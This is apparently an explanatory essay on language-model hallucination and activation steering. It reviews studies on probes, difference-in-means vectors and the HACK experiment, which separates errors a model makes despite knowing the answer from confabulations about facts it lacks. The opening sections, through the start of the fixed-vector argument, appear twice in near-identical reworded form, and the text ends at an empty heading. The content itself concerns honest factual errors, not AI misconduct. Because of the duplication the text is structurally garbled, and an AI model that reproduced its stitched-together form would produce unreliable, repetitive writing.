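# Confabulation and knowledge in model answers: when steering can restore a true answer and when it cannot

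## What it means for a model to know an answer, make one up, and be steered

A large language model answers a question by predicting the next piece of text, over and over. The facts it learned in training are stored in its weights, billions of numbers that stay fixed once training ends. Researchers call these facts parametric knowledge, to distinguish them from facts a user supplies in the prompt. Models also give false answers, usually as fluently as true ones. Much of the literature calls all of these "hallucinations", whether the model holds the right answer or never learned it.

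Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, answers "Polar bear" when asked plainly for the national animal of Greenland, which matches the answer key. When Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, put the same question after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate, the model answered "Arctic fox". *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an unfinished sentence, "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of". A model that learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may still finish it with "Portland", and unless it guesses correctly, it will get her birthplace wrong whatever the wording.

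"Arctic fox" and "Portland" are both short, specific and wrong, and a reader who sees only the answers cannot tell in which case the model knows the right one. "Arctic fox" is an error despite knowledge, the type of hallucination Simhi and colleagues call HK+, and "Portland" is an error from ignorance, which they call HK−.

The difference matters for correcting answers with steering, a family of methods that change a model's internal numbers while it produces an answer but leave its weights alone. Steering may be able to turn "Arctic fox" back into "Polar bear". Whether it could ever turn "Portland" into the right city depends on what information the change can contain, which requires looking at how steering works.

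### Reading and changing activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back to it. In Llama-3-8B the list is 4,096 numbers long. The numbers a model computes at each layer are its activations. They depend on the text, while the model's weights stay fixed. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a score for every possible next token, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

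Cheang and colleagues, following earlier work by Geva and others, describe how a fact gets through this stack. Early layers add attributes of Obama at the position of the name "Barack Obama". Middle layers use attention, which moves information between tokens, to carry these attributes to the last token of the prompt. Upper layers then extract the attribute needed to complete the sentence, such as "Honolulu" if the sentence is about his birthplace.

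A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some property of the text or the answer. To build one, researchers run a model on many labeled examples, record the activations at one layer, and fit a weighted sum of them that separates the labels. The fact that this works suggests that a property can correspond to a direction, a vector in activation space along which the property increases. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) calls the general idea the linear representation hypothesis, but rests its case for steering on a weaker version, in which the structure need only be roughly linear and stable enough for interventions to work.

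Another way to get a direction, which takes less computation than fitting a classifier, is to average the activations for prompts that express the property and subtract the average for prompts that do not. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes this "difference-in-means" vector as a widely used estimator.

With a direction v in hand, researchers can add it to the residual stream:

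h' = h + αv

where h is the activation, h' the changed activation and α a number that sets the strength. *Latent Introspection* (2026) has a simple demonstration, with a vector taken from prompts that ask a model to talk about cats and matching prompts that ask it to talk about anything. Adding that vector during generation makes the model bring up cats unprompted.

Researchers can also take a direction away. Write v̂ for v scaled to length 1. The product h·v̂ measures how far h extends along that direction, and subtracting exactly that much leaves nothing along it:

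h' = h − (h·v̂)v̂

If h is (3, 4) and v̂ is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes this operation, called directional ablation, and addition as the two popular forms of steering. Both stop affecting the model as soon as someone switches them off, unlike fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights through further training.

### Three tests for "the model knows it"

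Researchers cannot look up a fact directly in a model's weights. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) state in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that an outsider cannot verify whether a model has a piece of knowledge, because the fact may be absent or just inaccessible. Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures, which give conflicting results.

The obvious test of whether a model knows an answer is to ask it several times, since sampling draws at random from the many answers its probabilities allow. Simhi and colleagues sort trivia questions by six such answers. A right answer can be a lucky guess, though repeated right answers make that less likely. The more serious problem is that repeated wrong answers don't show that the model lacks the right one. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found questions for which the right answer never appeared in 1,000 samples,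 although a probe ranked it above every false candidate. A model may also fail a question under one phrasing and answer it correctly under another.

Ranking can measure what a model knows without requiring it to generate an answer. Gekhman and colleagues collect plausible answers to a question, form every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, and define the model's knowledge as the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. A fraction of 1 is perfect knowledge. The score may be the probability of generating the answer, the probability that the model will endorse it as true, or the output of a probe, and these can give different results for the same fact. Knowledge under this definition therefore depends on the scoring method. It also depends on the candidates, because a model looks better informed than it is if the list omits the one false answer that tempts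 it. A model can also do well by guessing, so Gekhman and colleagues used only relations that are hard to guess, such as who wrote a given book.

The last test is to read the answer out of the activations with a probe. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes two probes, one that predicts the correct option and one that predicts the option the model is about to choose. The first was more accurate than the model's own answers, and the second often predicted the model's choice with over 90% accuracy. The same activations therefore contained information about both the correct answer and the mistake the model was about to make.

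This looks like the best evidence of the three, but it is also the easiest to misread, because a probe will use any feature that separates its labels. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked models to write out the conclusions of logical arguments and trained probes to predict which conclusions were correct. They then made the same prediction from ten crude features of the visible text, such as length and completeness. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the crude features reached an AUC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct case scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The models tended to fail by writing fragments, so the failures were visible in the text.

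A probe that seems to detect truth may also be detecting recall. "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" is false, but a model that produces it relies on a strong association between Obama and Chicago. Cheang and colleagues separated such errors from weakly associated ones, such as "Portland", by blocking attention from the name and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. On Llama-3-8B, existing detection methods identified the weakly associated errors with an AUC of about 0.86 to 0.93, but the strongly associated errors with an AUC of only about 0.48 to 0.69, in some cases no better than chance. The team acknowledges that part of the overlap between strongly associated errors and true answers follows from how they sorted them, but interventions on other parts of the network gave similar results. The activations were a much better indicator of whether the model was recalling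 an association than of whether its answer was true.

Even a good probe has further limits. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a model can recognise a wrong answer without having the right one, so a probe that flags "Portland" may be detecting uncertainty. The information a probe decodes may also play no part in producing the model's output. If a linear probe finds nothing, that shows only that the fact is not in linear form at the layers examined.

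"The model knows the answer" is shorthand for a result on one of these tests, so the claim is only as reliable as that test.

### Confabulation

In psychology and medicine, confabulation is the production of false accounts that fill gaps in memory, without any intent to deceive, often after brain damage. Machine learning researchers have adopted the word because of the resemblance, but they disagree about which model errors it covers. Judging by an audit of the field's papers by Kim and colleagues, they are no more consistent about "hallucination". Kim and colleagues call an error a confabulation if every rewording, instruction and sampling setting they try yields a wrong answer and none yields an expression of doubt. This definition covers errors about facts the model never learned as well as facts it stores but cannot reach. Trying more wordings can only remove questions from the category,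 so they treat their count as an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge.

Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, use "confabulation" more narrowly, to mean inventing facts about entities the model does not know. In their opening example, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", a disease that does not exist, by listing headaches, facial pain and numbness.

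The term "confabulation" is most useful for identifying which errors can be repaired if it means a fluent, specific, false answer from a model that lacks the fact. By this definition, "Portland" is a confabulation and "Arctic fox" is not. When the fact is stored in the weights but the model doesn't produce it when asked, the error is a recall failure. Calling that error confabulation would obscure the fact's presence in the model, which is the one thing that might make the error repairable.

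### Why a fixed vector cannot hold the answer

Simhi and colleagues use steering to check how they sorted questions. They reason that steering brings in no outside data, so if it replaces a false answer with a true one, the true answer must already have been in the weights. I think this is right for the usual kind of steering vector, but the argument has unstated steps, one of which can fail.

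## What it means for a model to know an answer, make one up, and be steered

A large language model answers a question by predicting the text that should come next, one piece at a time. The facts it uses are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers set during training and fixed afterward. Researchers call these facts parametric knowledge to distinguish them from facts a user supplies in the prompt. Models also produce false answers, usually in the same fluent tone as true ones. Much of the literature calls all of these "hallucinations", whether the model has the right answer stored in its weights or never learned it.

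Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, answers "Polar bear" when asked plainly for the national animal of Greenland, which matches the answer key. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) put the same question after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate, and the model answered "Arctic fox". *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the unfinished sentence "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" as an illustration. A model that learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may still finish it with "Portland", and unless it makes a lucky guess, it will get her birthplace wrong however the prompt is worded.

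"Arctic fox" and "Portland" are both short, specific and wrong, and a reader who sees only the answers cannot tell in which case the model knows the correct one. "Arctic fox" is an error despite knowledge, and "Portland" is an error from ignorance. Simhi and colleagues label the first kind of hallucination HK+ and the second HK−.

This difference affects whether steering can correct an answer. Steering methods change a model's internal numbers while it produces an answer, but leave its weights alone. They might turn "Arctic fox" back into "Polar bear". Whether they could ever turn "Portland" into the right city depends on what the change can contain, which requires looking at the mechanism.

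### Reading and changing activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. Each token has a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer computes something from that list and adds the result back in. In Llama-3-8B the list is 4,096 numbers long. The numbers a model computes at each layer are its activations, which change with every text, while its weights stay fixed. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a score for every possible next token, and the scores into probabilities.

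Cheang and colleagues, following earlier work by Geva and others, describe how a fact moves through this stack. When a prompt mentions Barack Obama, early layers add information about his attributes at the position of his name. Middle layers use attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, to carry this information to the last token of the prompt. Upper layers then extract the attribute needed to complete the sentence, which is "Honolulu" if the sentence is about his birthplace.

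A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text or the answer from a model's activations. To build one, researchers run the model on many labelled examples, record the activations at one layer, and fit a weighted sum of them that separates the labels. The success of this method suggests that a property can correspond to a direction, a vector in activation space along which the property increases. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) calls the general idea the linear representation hypothesis, but bases its case for steering on a weaker version, in which the structure need only be roughly linear and stable enough for interventions to work.

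Subtracting the average activations for prompts that do not express a property from the average for prompts that do gives a direction with less compute than fitting a classifier. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes this "difference-in-means" vector as a widely used estimator.

With a direction v in hand, researchers can add it to the residual stream:

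h' = h + αv

where h is the activation, h' the changed activation and α a number that sets the strength. *Latent Introspection* (2026) has a simple demonstration, with a vector taken from prompts that ask a model to talk about cats and matching prompts that ask it to talk about anything. Adding that vector during generation makes the model bring up cats unprompted.

Researchers can also take a direction away. Write v̂ for v scaled to length 1. The product h·v̂ measures how far h extends along that direction, and subtracting exactly that much leaves nothing along it:

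h' = h − (h·v̂)v̂

If h is (3, 4) and v̂ is (1, 0), directional ablation changes h to (0, 4). *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes directional ablation and addition as two popular forms of steering. Both stop having any effect as soon as they are switched off, unlike fine-tuning, which changes the weights through further training.

### Three tests for "the model knows it"

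No one can look up a fact directly in a model's weights. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) concede in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that an outsider cannot verify whether a model knows a fact, since the fact may be absent or present but inaccessible. Researchers therefore use indirect measures, which can give conflicting results.

The obvious test of whether a model knows an answer is to ask it several times, since random sampling can produce different answers to the same question. Simhi and colleagues sort trivia questions using six answers to each. A right answer can be a lucky guess, though a run of right answers makes that less likely. Wrong answers are harder to interpret. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found questions on which 1,000 samples never contained the right answer, even though a probe ranked it above every false candidate. A model may also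 fail a question under one phrasing and answer it correctly under another.

Ranking can measure a model's knowledge without requiring it to generate an answer. Gekhman and colleagues collect plausible answers to a question, form every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, and define the model's knowledge as the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. A fraction of 1 is perfect knowledge. The score may be the probability of generating the answer, the probability that the model will endorse it as true, or the output of a probe, and the result for the same fact can depend on which score is used. The result also depends on the candidates. If the list omits a false answer that the model favors, the measure overstates the model's knowledge. A model can also do well by guessing, so Gekhman and colleagues used only relations that are hard to guess, such as who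 wrote a given book.

The remaining test is to read the answer out of the activations with a probe. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports results for two probes, one that predicts the correct option and one that predicts the option the model chooses. The first was more accurate than the model's own answers, and the second often predicted the model's choice with over 90% accuracy. The activations therefore contained information about both the correct answer and the mistake the model was about to make.

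That apparently strong evidence is easy to misread, because a probe will use whatever separates its labels. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked models to write out the conclusions of logical arguments and trained probes to predict which conclusions were correct. They then tried ten crude features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it was complete. On a model with 4 billion weights, under strict grading, the crude features had an AUC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The models tended to fail by writing fragments, so the failures were visible in the text.

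A probe meant to detect truth may also be picking up recall. "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" is false, but a model that produces it is drawing on a strong association between Obama and Chicago. Cheang and colleagues separated such errors from weakly associated ones like "Portland" by blocking attention from the name and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Existing detection methods picked out the weakly associated errors of Llama-3-8B with an AUC of about 0.86 to 0.93, but the strongly associated errors with an AUC of only about 0.48 to 0.69, in some cases no better than chance. The team acknowledges that some of the similarity between strongly associated errors and true answers follows from how it sorted them, but interventions on other parts of the network showed the same pattern. The activations carried much more information about whether the model was recalling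 an association than about whether its answer was true.

Gekhman and colleagues point out that a model can recognise a wrong answer without having the right one, so even a good probe that flags "Portland" may be detecting uncertainty. The model may also not use the information a probe decodes when it produces its output. If a linear probe finds nothing, that shows only that the fact is not present in linear form at the layers examined. "The model knows the answer" is therefore shorthand for a result on one of these tests, and its reliability depends on the test used.

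### Confabulation

In psychology and medicine, confabulation means filling gaps in memory with false accounts, without intending to deceive, often after brain damage. Machine learning researchers have borrowed the word but define it in different ways, and an audit of the field's papers by Kim and colleagues suggests that they use "hallucination" no more consistently. Kim and colleagues call an error a confabulation if every rewording, instruction and sampling setting they try yields a wrong answer and none yields an expression of doubt. This definition covers both facts the model never learned and facts it stores but cannot access. Trying more wordings can only remove questions from the category, by producing a right answer, so they treat their count as an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge.

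*Where Confabulation Lives* (Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, 2025) uses "confabulation" more narrowly, for inventing facts about entities the model does not know. In its opening example, Llama-3-8B was asked about the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", a disease that does not exist, and listed headaches, facial pain and numbness.

For matching repairs to failures, "confabulation" is most useful when it means a fluent, specific, false answer that a model gives when it lacks the fact. By this definition, "Portland" is a confabulation and "Arctic fox" is not. If the model has the fact stored in its weights but does not produce it when asked, the failure is one of recall. Calling that confabulation would hide that the model has the fact, which is the one thing that might make the failure repairable.

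### Why a fixed vector cannot hold the answer

Simhi and colleagues use steering to check how they sorted their questions. They reason that steering adds no outside data, so if it changes a false answer to a true one, the true answer must already have been in the weights. This argument holds for the usual kind of steering vector, but it needs additional steps, one of which can fail.

Their vector is the average activation over correctly answered questions minus the average over wrongly answered ones, with about 700 training examples of each. Each example contributes a part shared with the others, such as the state that accompanies a right answer, and a part specific to it, such as a representation of polar bears. Averaging keeps the shared part. If the specific parts have similar lengths and point in unrelated directions, the average of n of them shrinks to roughly 1/√n of that length, or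 about 1/26 for 700 examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) documents this shrinkage in real vectors. When individual activation differences point in different directions, the averaged vector is short relative to them and steering is less reliable. The little that remains of the specific parts comes from the training questions, which don't include the test questions.

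So the vector is the same for a question about Greenland as for one about the Java Trench. If it contained an answer, it would push the same answer into both, much as the cat vector produces cats. When one vector corrects the answers to a hundred questions, and each answer is different, the correct answers must have come from the model's weights or from luck, because neither the vector nor the prompt supplied them. The same argument applies to directional ablation. The amount it removes varies from question to question, but that amount is a single number along a fixed line, which cannot specify a city.

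Steering can produce a true answer by luck, even when the model doesn't know it. Moving the model off a false answer gives another answer a chance, and when the only options are YES and NO, the other answer is the true one. A vector may also favour common answers such as "London", which will be right for some share of questions about cities. Researchers can measure the effect of luck by steering the model on questions whose answers it lacks and counting how many it still gets right. A failure to restore the true answer does not by itself show that the model lacks the fact, because the vector may have been a poor one or the layer the wrong one.

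A fixed vector can carry things that are the same for many questions. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) takes its activations from the last token of the question, before the model answers, and notes that the resulting vectors reflect whether the model knows the answer, not whether the answer it gives is correct. Abstention is also the same across questions, since "I don't know" fits a question about Brenda Johnston's birthplace and many others. Ardoin and colleagues took one vector from questions about celebrities and applied it to questions about proteins, airports and law. The model invented fewer answers as they steered harder against confabulation. In their opening example, the steered model replied that Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder does not exist.

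Some steering vectors change with the question. *Nudging Hidden States* (2026), which studies models that take audio input, builds a new vector for each question by comparing the model's activations on the same input under different prompts, one of which includes a short cue to reason in steps. The premise that the vector is the same for every question is false here, but the conclusion still holds because the vector is built without the true answer. Everything it contains comes from the model's weights and the input.

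The argument does fail when the answer is used to make the vector. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, gave a real city the codename "City 12345" and trained a vector on distances and compass directions between it and other cities. They added the vector to Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, only where the codename appeared. The model could then, to a useful extent, name the real city and answer other questions about it. An untrained vector, made by subtracting the codename's activations from the real city's, also worked well in early layers. The weights had never held the fact that City 12345 was, say, Tokyo. The vector supplied that link, which let the model use what its weights already held about Tokyo. This is closer to writing the fact into the prompt than to restoring a lost answer, so anyone who reports a restored answer has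 to show that it was not used to make the vector.

### A worked example with invented scores

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model gives each candidate answer a score, then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. This is a simplification, because real models score tokens. Suppose steering lowers the score of the leading false answer by 3.

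| Invented case | Candidate | Score before | Share before | Score after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fact | False answer | 8.0 | 73% | 5.0 | 12% |
| Known fact | True answer | 7.0 | 27% | 7.0 | 88% |
| Unknown fact | False name A | 5.0 | 39% | 2.0 | 3% |
| Unknown fact | False name B | 4.8 | 32% | 4.8 | 50% |
| Unknown fact | False name C | 4.7 | 29% | 4.7 | 46% |
| Unknown fact | True name | 1.0 | 0.7% | 1.0 | 1.1% |

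With the known fact, the true answer was already in second place, so weakening its rival was enough to restore it, without anyone telling the model the answer. With the unknown fact, the same intervention replaces one false name with another, and an experimenter who counted changed answers would record a success. Bringing the true name to the top by lowering the others would require pushing all three false names below 1.0 while leaving the true one alone, which takes knowing the answer. Getting the model to abstain is much easier. If "I don't know" has a score of 4.0, raising it by 3 puts it ahead of all four names, with 74% of the probability.

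The example ignores the fact that the false answer changes from question to question. It is "Arctic fox" for one and "Pacific Ocean" for another, and a fixed vector doesn't store each false answer. The vector has to act on something the errors share, which later layers then convert into a lower score for each question's false answer. Whether a given model has such a shared feature has to be tested by experiment.

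In a simpler setting, Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and asked for YES or NO. It scored YES above NO every time, so it always answered YES, but the gap between the two scores tended to be larger for valid conclusions (AUC 0.887). Moving the cutoff by one constant, fitted on other logical structures, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The constant was the same for every question, so it carried no information about which conclusions were valid. This method shifted the output scores, not the activations, so it is not steering in the strict sense. On a harder task, the model had to judge where an ant ends up after four to six moves on a grid. It again always answered YES, but the score gap had an AUC of only 0.54 and a probe reached only 0.58, so there was almost no information for a new cutoff to use.

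## Trivia questions sorted by what the model knew

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to steer models toward true answers, did not separate questions the model could answer from questions it could not. The team worked with LLaMA, an open model from Meta. Its attention layers consist of many heads, which work in parallel and each move their own information between tokens. In certain heads, activations differed clearly between true and false statements. At every token the model generated, the team shifted the activations of a few of these heads along the direction from the mean for false statements to the mean for true ones.

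TruthfulQA is a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions from people and models. Steering raised the share of truthful answers on these questions from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions.

An answer can be truthful without containing the fact, so this doesn't mean that steering brought back the facts for a third of the questions. In an online summary of *Inference-Time Intervention*, the reference answer to one example question is "I have no comment". Li and colleagues also found a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness, as one would expect if some of the gain came from answers that assert less.

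The summary also reports that probes on these heads reached 83% accuracy on TruthfulQA, while the model's own answers reached 30%. Some of this gap may arise because judging a statement is easier than producing an answer, and random guessing would judge half of all statements correctly. To find out how much of the gap comes from facts the model knew but failed to give, researchers have to establish what it knows question by question.

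### Sorting first, then repairing

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, did this sorting before they steered. They sampled five answers to each question and counted the right ones:

- With no right answers, they concluded that the model does not know. It needs outside information or more training.
- With one to three, the model considers the right answer among others, without a clear preference. They thought steering was unlikely to help here and suggested abstention.
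- With four or five, the model knows, and steering might bring the answer out.

They kept only the questions with four or five right answers. To make Llama-2-7B fail on some of them, they put three question-and-answer pairs with false answers in front, such as one giving helium as the element with the symbol H. The prompt labelled each of these answers "wrong answer", so a model that then gave a false answer was arguably following the prompt.

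Without steering, the model answered 49.4% of the test questions correctly. Steering the attention layers raised accuracy to 57.0%. If this made no right answers wrong, it corrected about 15% of the errors. Steering the residual stream on every question cut accuracy to 13.9% and damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Steering the residual stream only at layers where a classifier detected a coming error raised accuracy to 62.2%.

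Later the same year, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, introduced the labels HK+ for errors despite knowledge and HK− for errors from ignorance. They also tried a simpler repair, adding an instruction before the prompt that told the model to be factual and precise regardless of any problems in the text. Across three models and two sets of questions, the instruction corrected between 9% and 51% of HK+ errors but only about 1% to 3% of HK− errors. The team attributes even those HK− corrections to questions it had sorted wrongly.

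The result depends on how the errors were sorted. An error counts as HK+ because a change of prompt turned a right answer into a wrong one, so it is not very surprising that another change of prompt can restore the right answer. In one of the four conditions, the prompts that caused the errors were themselves paraphrases of "Generate answers that are entirely factual and precise". The repair added nearly the same sentence and still corrected 17% to 34% of the errors, so some of the benefit must come from changing the wording at all.

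The wording of the instruction also affected recovery. After three false examples, Mistral recovered 51% of its known answers on one set of questions with the original instruction and 16% with a paraphrase. Few errors from ignorance were corrected with either version, at most 3.4% in any condition.

### The 2025 steering experiment

In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues used steering to check their labels. They tested Mistral-7B-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. They drew 30,000 questions from each and kept those with answers of at most five tokens.

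The researchers collected six answers to every question, using a prompt with three solved examples. One answer was greedy, meaning the model always took the most probable next token. The other five were random samples at a temperature of 0.5, which favors likely tokens more than the model's own probabilities do. The researchers counted a question as known if all six answers matched the answer key and as unknown if none did. Llama knew 66.0% of the TriviaQA questions (15,829) and did not know 30.6% (7,356). On Natural Questions, the figures were 30.8% and 64.4%. The researchers set aside the few questions with one to five matches.

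The next step was to produce errors on the known questions. The team wrote four kinds of prompt:

- **Truthful:** instructions to be accurate, like the one that led Llama to answer "Arctic fox".
- **Persona:** requests for help in the voice of some character, such as a nervous grandmother.
- **Alice-Bob:** a story with typing errors in which Bob, the weaker of two students, needs only half marks to pass a test.
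- **Realistic:** mostly ordinary requests for help and carefully written instructions of the sort a user might really send.

The models wrongly answered 3.7% to 6.4% of the known questions in TriviaQA and 7.1% to 13.9% of those in Natural Questions. Mistral, for example, placed the Java Trench in the Pacific instead of the Indian Ocean. Among questions that two models both knew, only 9% to 16% of their errors were shared, so a list of "hard questions" made with one model would be of little use for another.

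The team built the difference-in-means vector from activations recorded at the last token of each answer. They added it with a strength of 5 at the 48 attention heads whose activations best separated right answers from false ones. They built separate vectors for errors despite knowledge and errors from ignorance, which gave both types a fair chance of being corrected. They planned to use 1,000 questions per class, with 70% for building the vector, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing, and to repeat everything with three random splits. Some classes must have been smaller, because Llama made only 842 errors on known TriviaQA questions in the Truthful condition. The published percentages fit a test set of 169.

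The table gives the share of errors that steering corrected in Llama.

| Prompt | TriviaQA: errors despite knowledge | TriviaQA: errors from ignorance | Natural Questions: errors despite knowledge | Natural Questions: errors from ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 16.8% | 4.7% | 18.6% | 3.4% |
| Persona | 16.0% | 7.4% | 18.8% | 3.6% |
| Alice-Bob | 13.4% | 7.5% | 11.2% | 2.2% |
| Realistic | 15.8% | 4.9% | 19.0% | 5.4% |

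The other two models gave similar results. Across all three, steering corrected 13% to 21% of errors despite knowledge on TriviaQA and 5% to 7% of errors from ignorance. On Natural Questions, the ranges were 7% to 23% and 2% to 7%. Steering corrected a larger share of errors despite knowledge in all 24 comparisons, though the difference was sometimes small. For Gemma on Natural Questions with the Alice-Bob prompt, the rates were 7.3% and 4.9%.

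### Why most known answers stayed lost

Even in the best condition, steering corrected fewer than a quarter of the errors despite knowledge. The model had answered each of these questions correctly six times out of six, so failed steering is very weak evidence of ignorance.

The rate is low partly because the team deliberately chose a gentle setting. In a tuning run on Llama with Natural Questions, they compared several places to intervene and two strengths. The chosen setting corrected 13% of the errors the model made despite knowing the answer, and kept 98% of the right answers. Doubling the strength corrected 29% but kept only 90%. Steering the MLP layers, the parts of the network that process each token separately, corrected 32% and kept 85%. Steering the residual stream kept none of the right answers.

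The vector came from activations recorded after the answer, which may also have lowered the rate, because steering has to work before the model answers. In earlier experiments, Simhi and colleagues found that vectors taken from before the answer were better at producing the right answer. They tested this only on questions whose answers appeared in a supplied text, so the result may not hold for facts stored in the model's weights.

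Steering every known TriviaQA question would break more right answers than it would correct errors, for all three models under every prompt, because right answers are much more common than errors on these questions. In Llama's Truthful condition, steering corrected 16.8% of 842 errors, or about 141 answers. It also broke 4.5% of the right answers. Simhi and colleagues report 14,987 of those, so steering every known question would lose about 680. The experiment used steering to test labels, not to improve a product, so this loss isn't a flaw in it, but anyone who wants to use this kind of steering as a repair would first need to find the errors.

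Errors that a model makes despite knowing the answer are hard to identify. In their 2024 work, Simhi and colleagues trained linear classifiers on activations to sort answers into correct answers, errors despite knowledge and errors from ignorance. The classifiers sorted about half the answers correctly in the milder conditions and 60% to 70% when the prompt contained false examples, compared with a third for guessing.

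### "Unknown" answers that steering corrected

Steering corrected about one in twenty of the errors attributed to ignorance, though it should have corrected none if the model lacked those answers.

Some of these correct answers may be luck. Asked in TriviaQA how many pipers there are in "The Twelve Days of Christmas", Llama answered 12. The answer key has "Eleven", so the question went into the unknown group. Steering that moves the model from one small number to another will sometimes produce the right one. Exact matching can also miss correct answers, since "11" doesn't match "Eleven". Simhi and colleagues acknowledge this, although they found only one such case when they checked 40 supposed errors by hand.

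Others may be facts that six answers were too few to reveal. Suppose a model gives a false answer a probability of 80% and the true one 20%, with each answer a single token. These numbers are invented. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, which leaves the true answer with

0.2² / (0.2² + 0.8²) = 5.9%

The greedy answer will be false, and there is a 74% chance (0.941⁵) that all five samples will also miss the true one. The procedure would then label this question unknown, even though the true answer is the model's second choice and modest steering could make it the first.

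The labels for what the model knows also depend on the prompt. When the team varied the number, length and temperature of the samples, or swapped in different solved examples, more than 90% of questions generally kept their label. When the team removed the solved examples, only about 80% did.

Even an error rate of a few percent matters because the unknown group is large. In Llama's Truthful condition, correcting 4.7% of 7,356 unknown questions would yield about 348 right answers, more than twice the 141 from the errors despite knowledge. Simhi and colleagues reason that steering can only succeed where the model has the fact. If so, most of the facts it would recover here are ones their labels missed. But if those successes are luck, a corrected answer does not prove that the model knew it. The experiment does not measure how many of the 348 would be luck and how many would be knowledge the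 labels missed.

### Is the test circular?

The researchers assume that steering works only if the model knows the answer. They then use the success of steering to confirm their labels for what the model knew. The experiment would not force someone who doubted both the assumption and the labels to accept either.

The test was still informative because it could have failed. Equal correction rates for the two groups would have shown that something was wrong with the labels, the assumption or the vectors. The argument that a fixed vector cannot contain hundreds of different answers also supports the assumption independently of these results. It is still unclear whether knowledge is the best explanation for the gap.

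One rival explanation is that errors despite knowledge are easy to change. The team selected them because the model gives the right answer under one prompt and a wrong one under another, whereas it selected errors from ignorance because the model failed six times in a row. Almost any disturbance might therefore restore more right answers in the first group, whether or not it steers the model toward truth.

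*HACK* itself contains evidence of this fragility. Of the known questions that Llama, Gemma or Mistral got wrong under at least one of two kinds of prompt, only 29% to 47% were wrong under both. If the two kinds of prompt caused about the same number of errors, 36% to 55% of the errors under one disappear under the other. Both kinds are meant to cause errors, yet switching between them corrects more answers than steering did.

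This weakens the claim that steering worked because it moved activations in a "truthful" direction. The obvious control is a random vector of the same length applied to the same heads, but Simhi and colleagues do not report one. The result does not show that the model lacks the facts and, if anything, suggests that many of them are easy to elicit.

In the tuning run, as steering at the attention heads became stronger, corrections of errors despite knowledge rose from 13% to 29%, while corrections of errors from ignorance rose from 2.4% to 3.6%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 84 questions, which would mean that corrections of errors from ignorance rose only from two to three. This is slight evidence that the unknown answers were missing or far down the model's list, though a random vector might show the same pattern.

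Using separate vectors also complicates the comparison. The vector for errors despite knowledge comes from comparing two sets of questions that the model can answer. The vector for errors from ignorance comes from comparing questions it can answer with questions it cannot, so it may mostly reflect how familiar the subject is. Adding "familiarity" to a question about an obscure footballer could make the model more confident without helping it produce his name. Some of the gap between the two groups of errors could therefore come from the second vector being less suitable. Testing each vector on the other group of errors would help settle this.

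The experiment is good evidence that the labels separate answers that are easy to recover from those that are hard to recover. It is weaker evidence that the model doesn't store the hard ones, because a model may store a fact and still consistently fail to produce it, as the team acknowledges.

These induced errors may not represent the ones that users see, which Simhi and colleagues call a main limitation of their work. Their Realistic prompts partly address this, as does a check in which a probe trained on errors from one kind of prompt lost less than five percentage points of accuracy when detecting errors from the others. A mistake that appears without any unusual prompt could still have a different cause.

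### Confident errors despite knowledge

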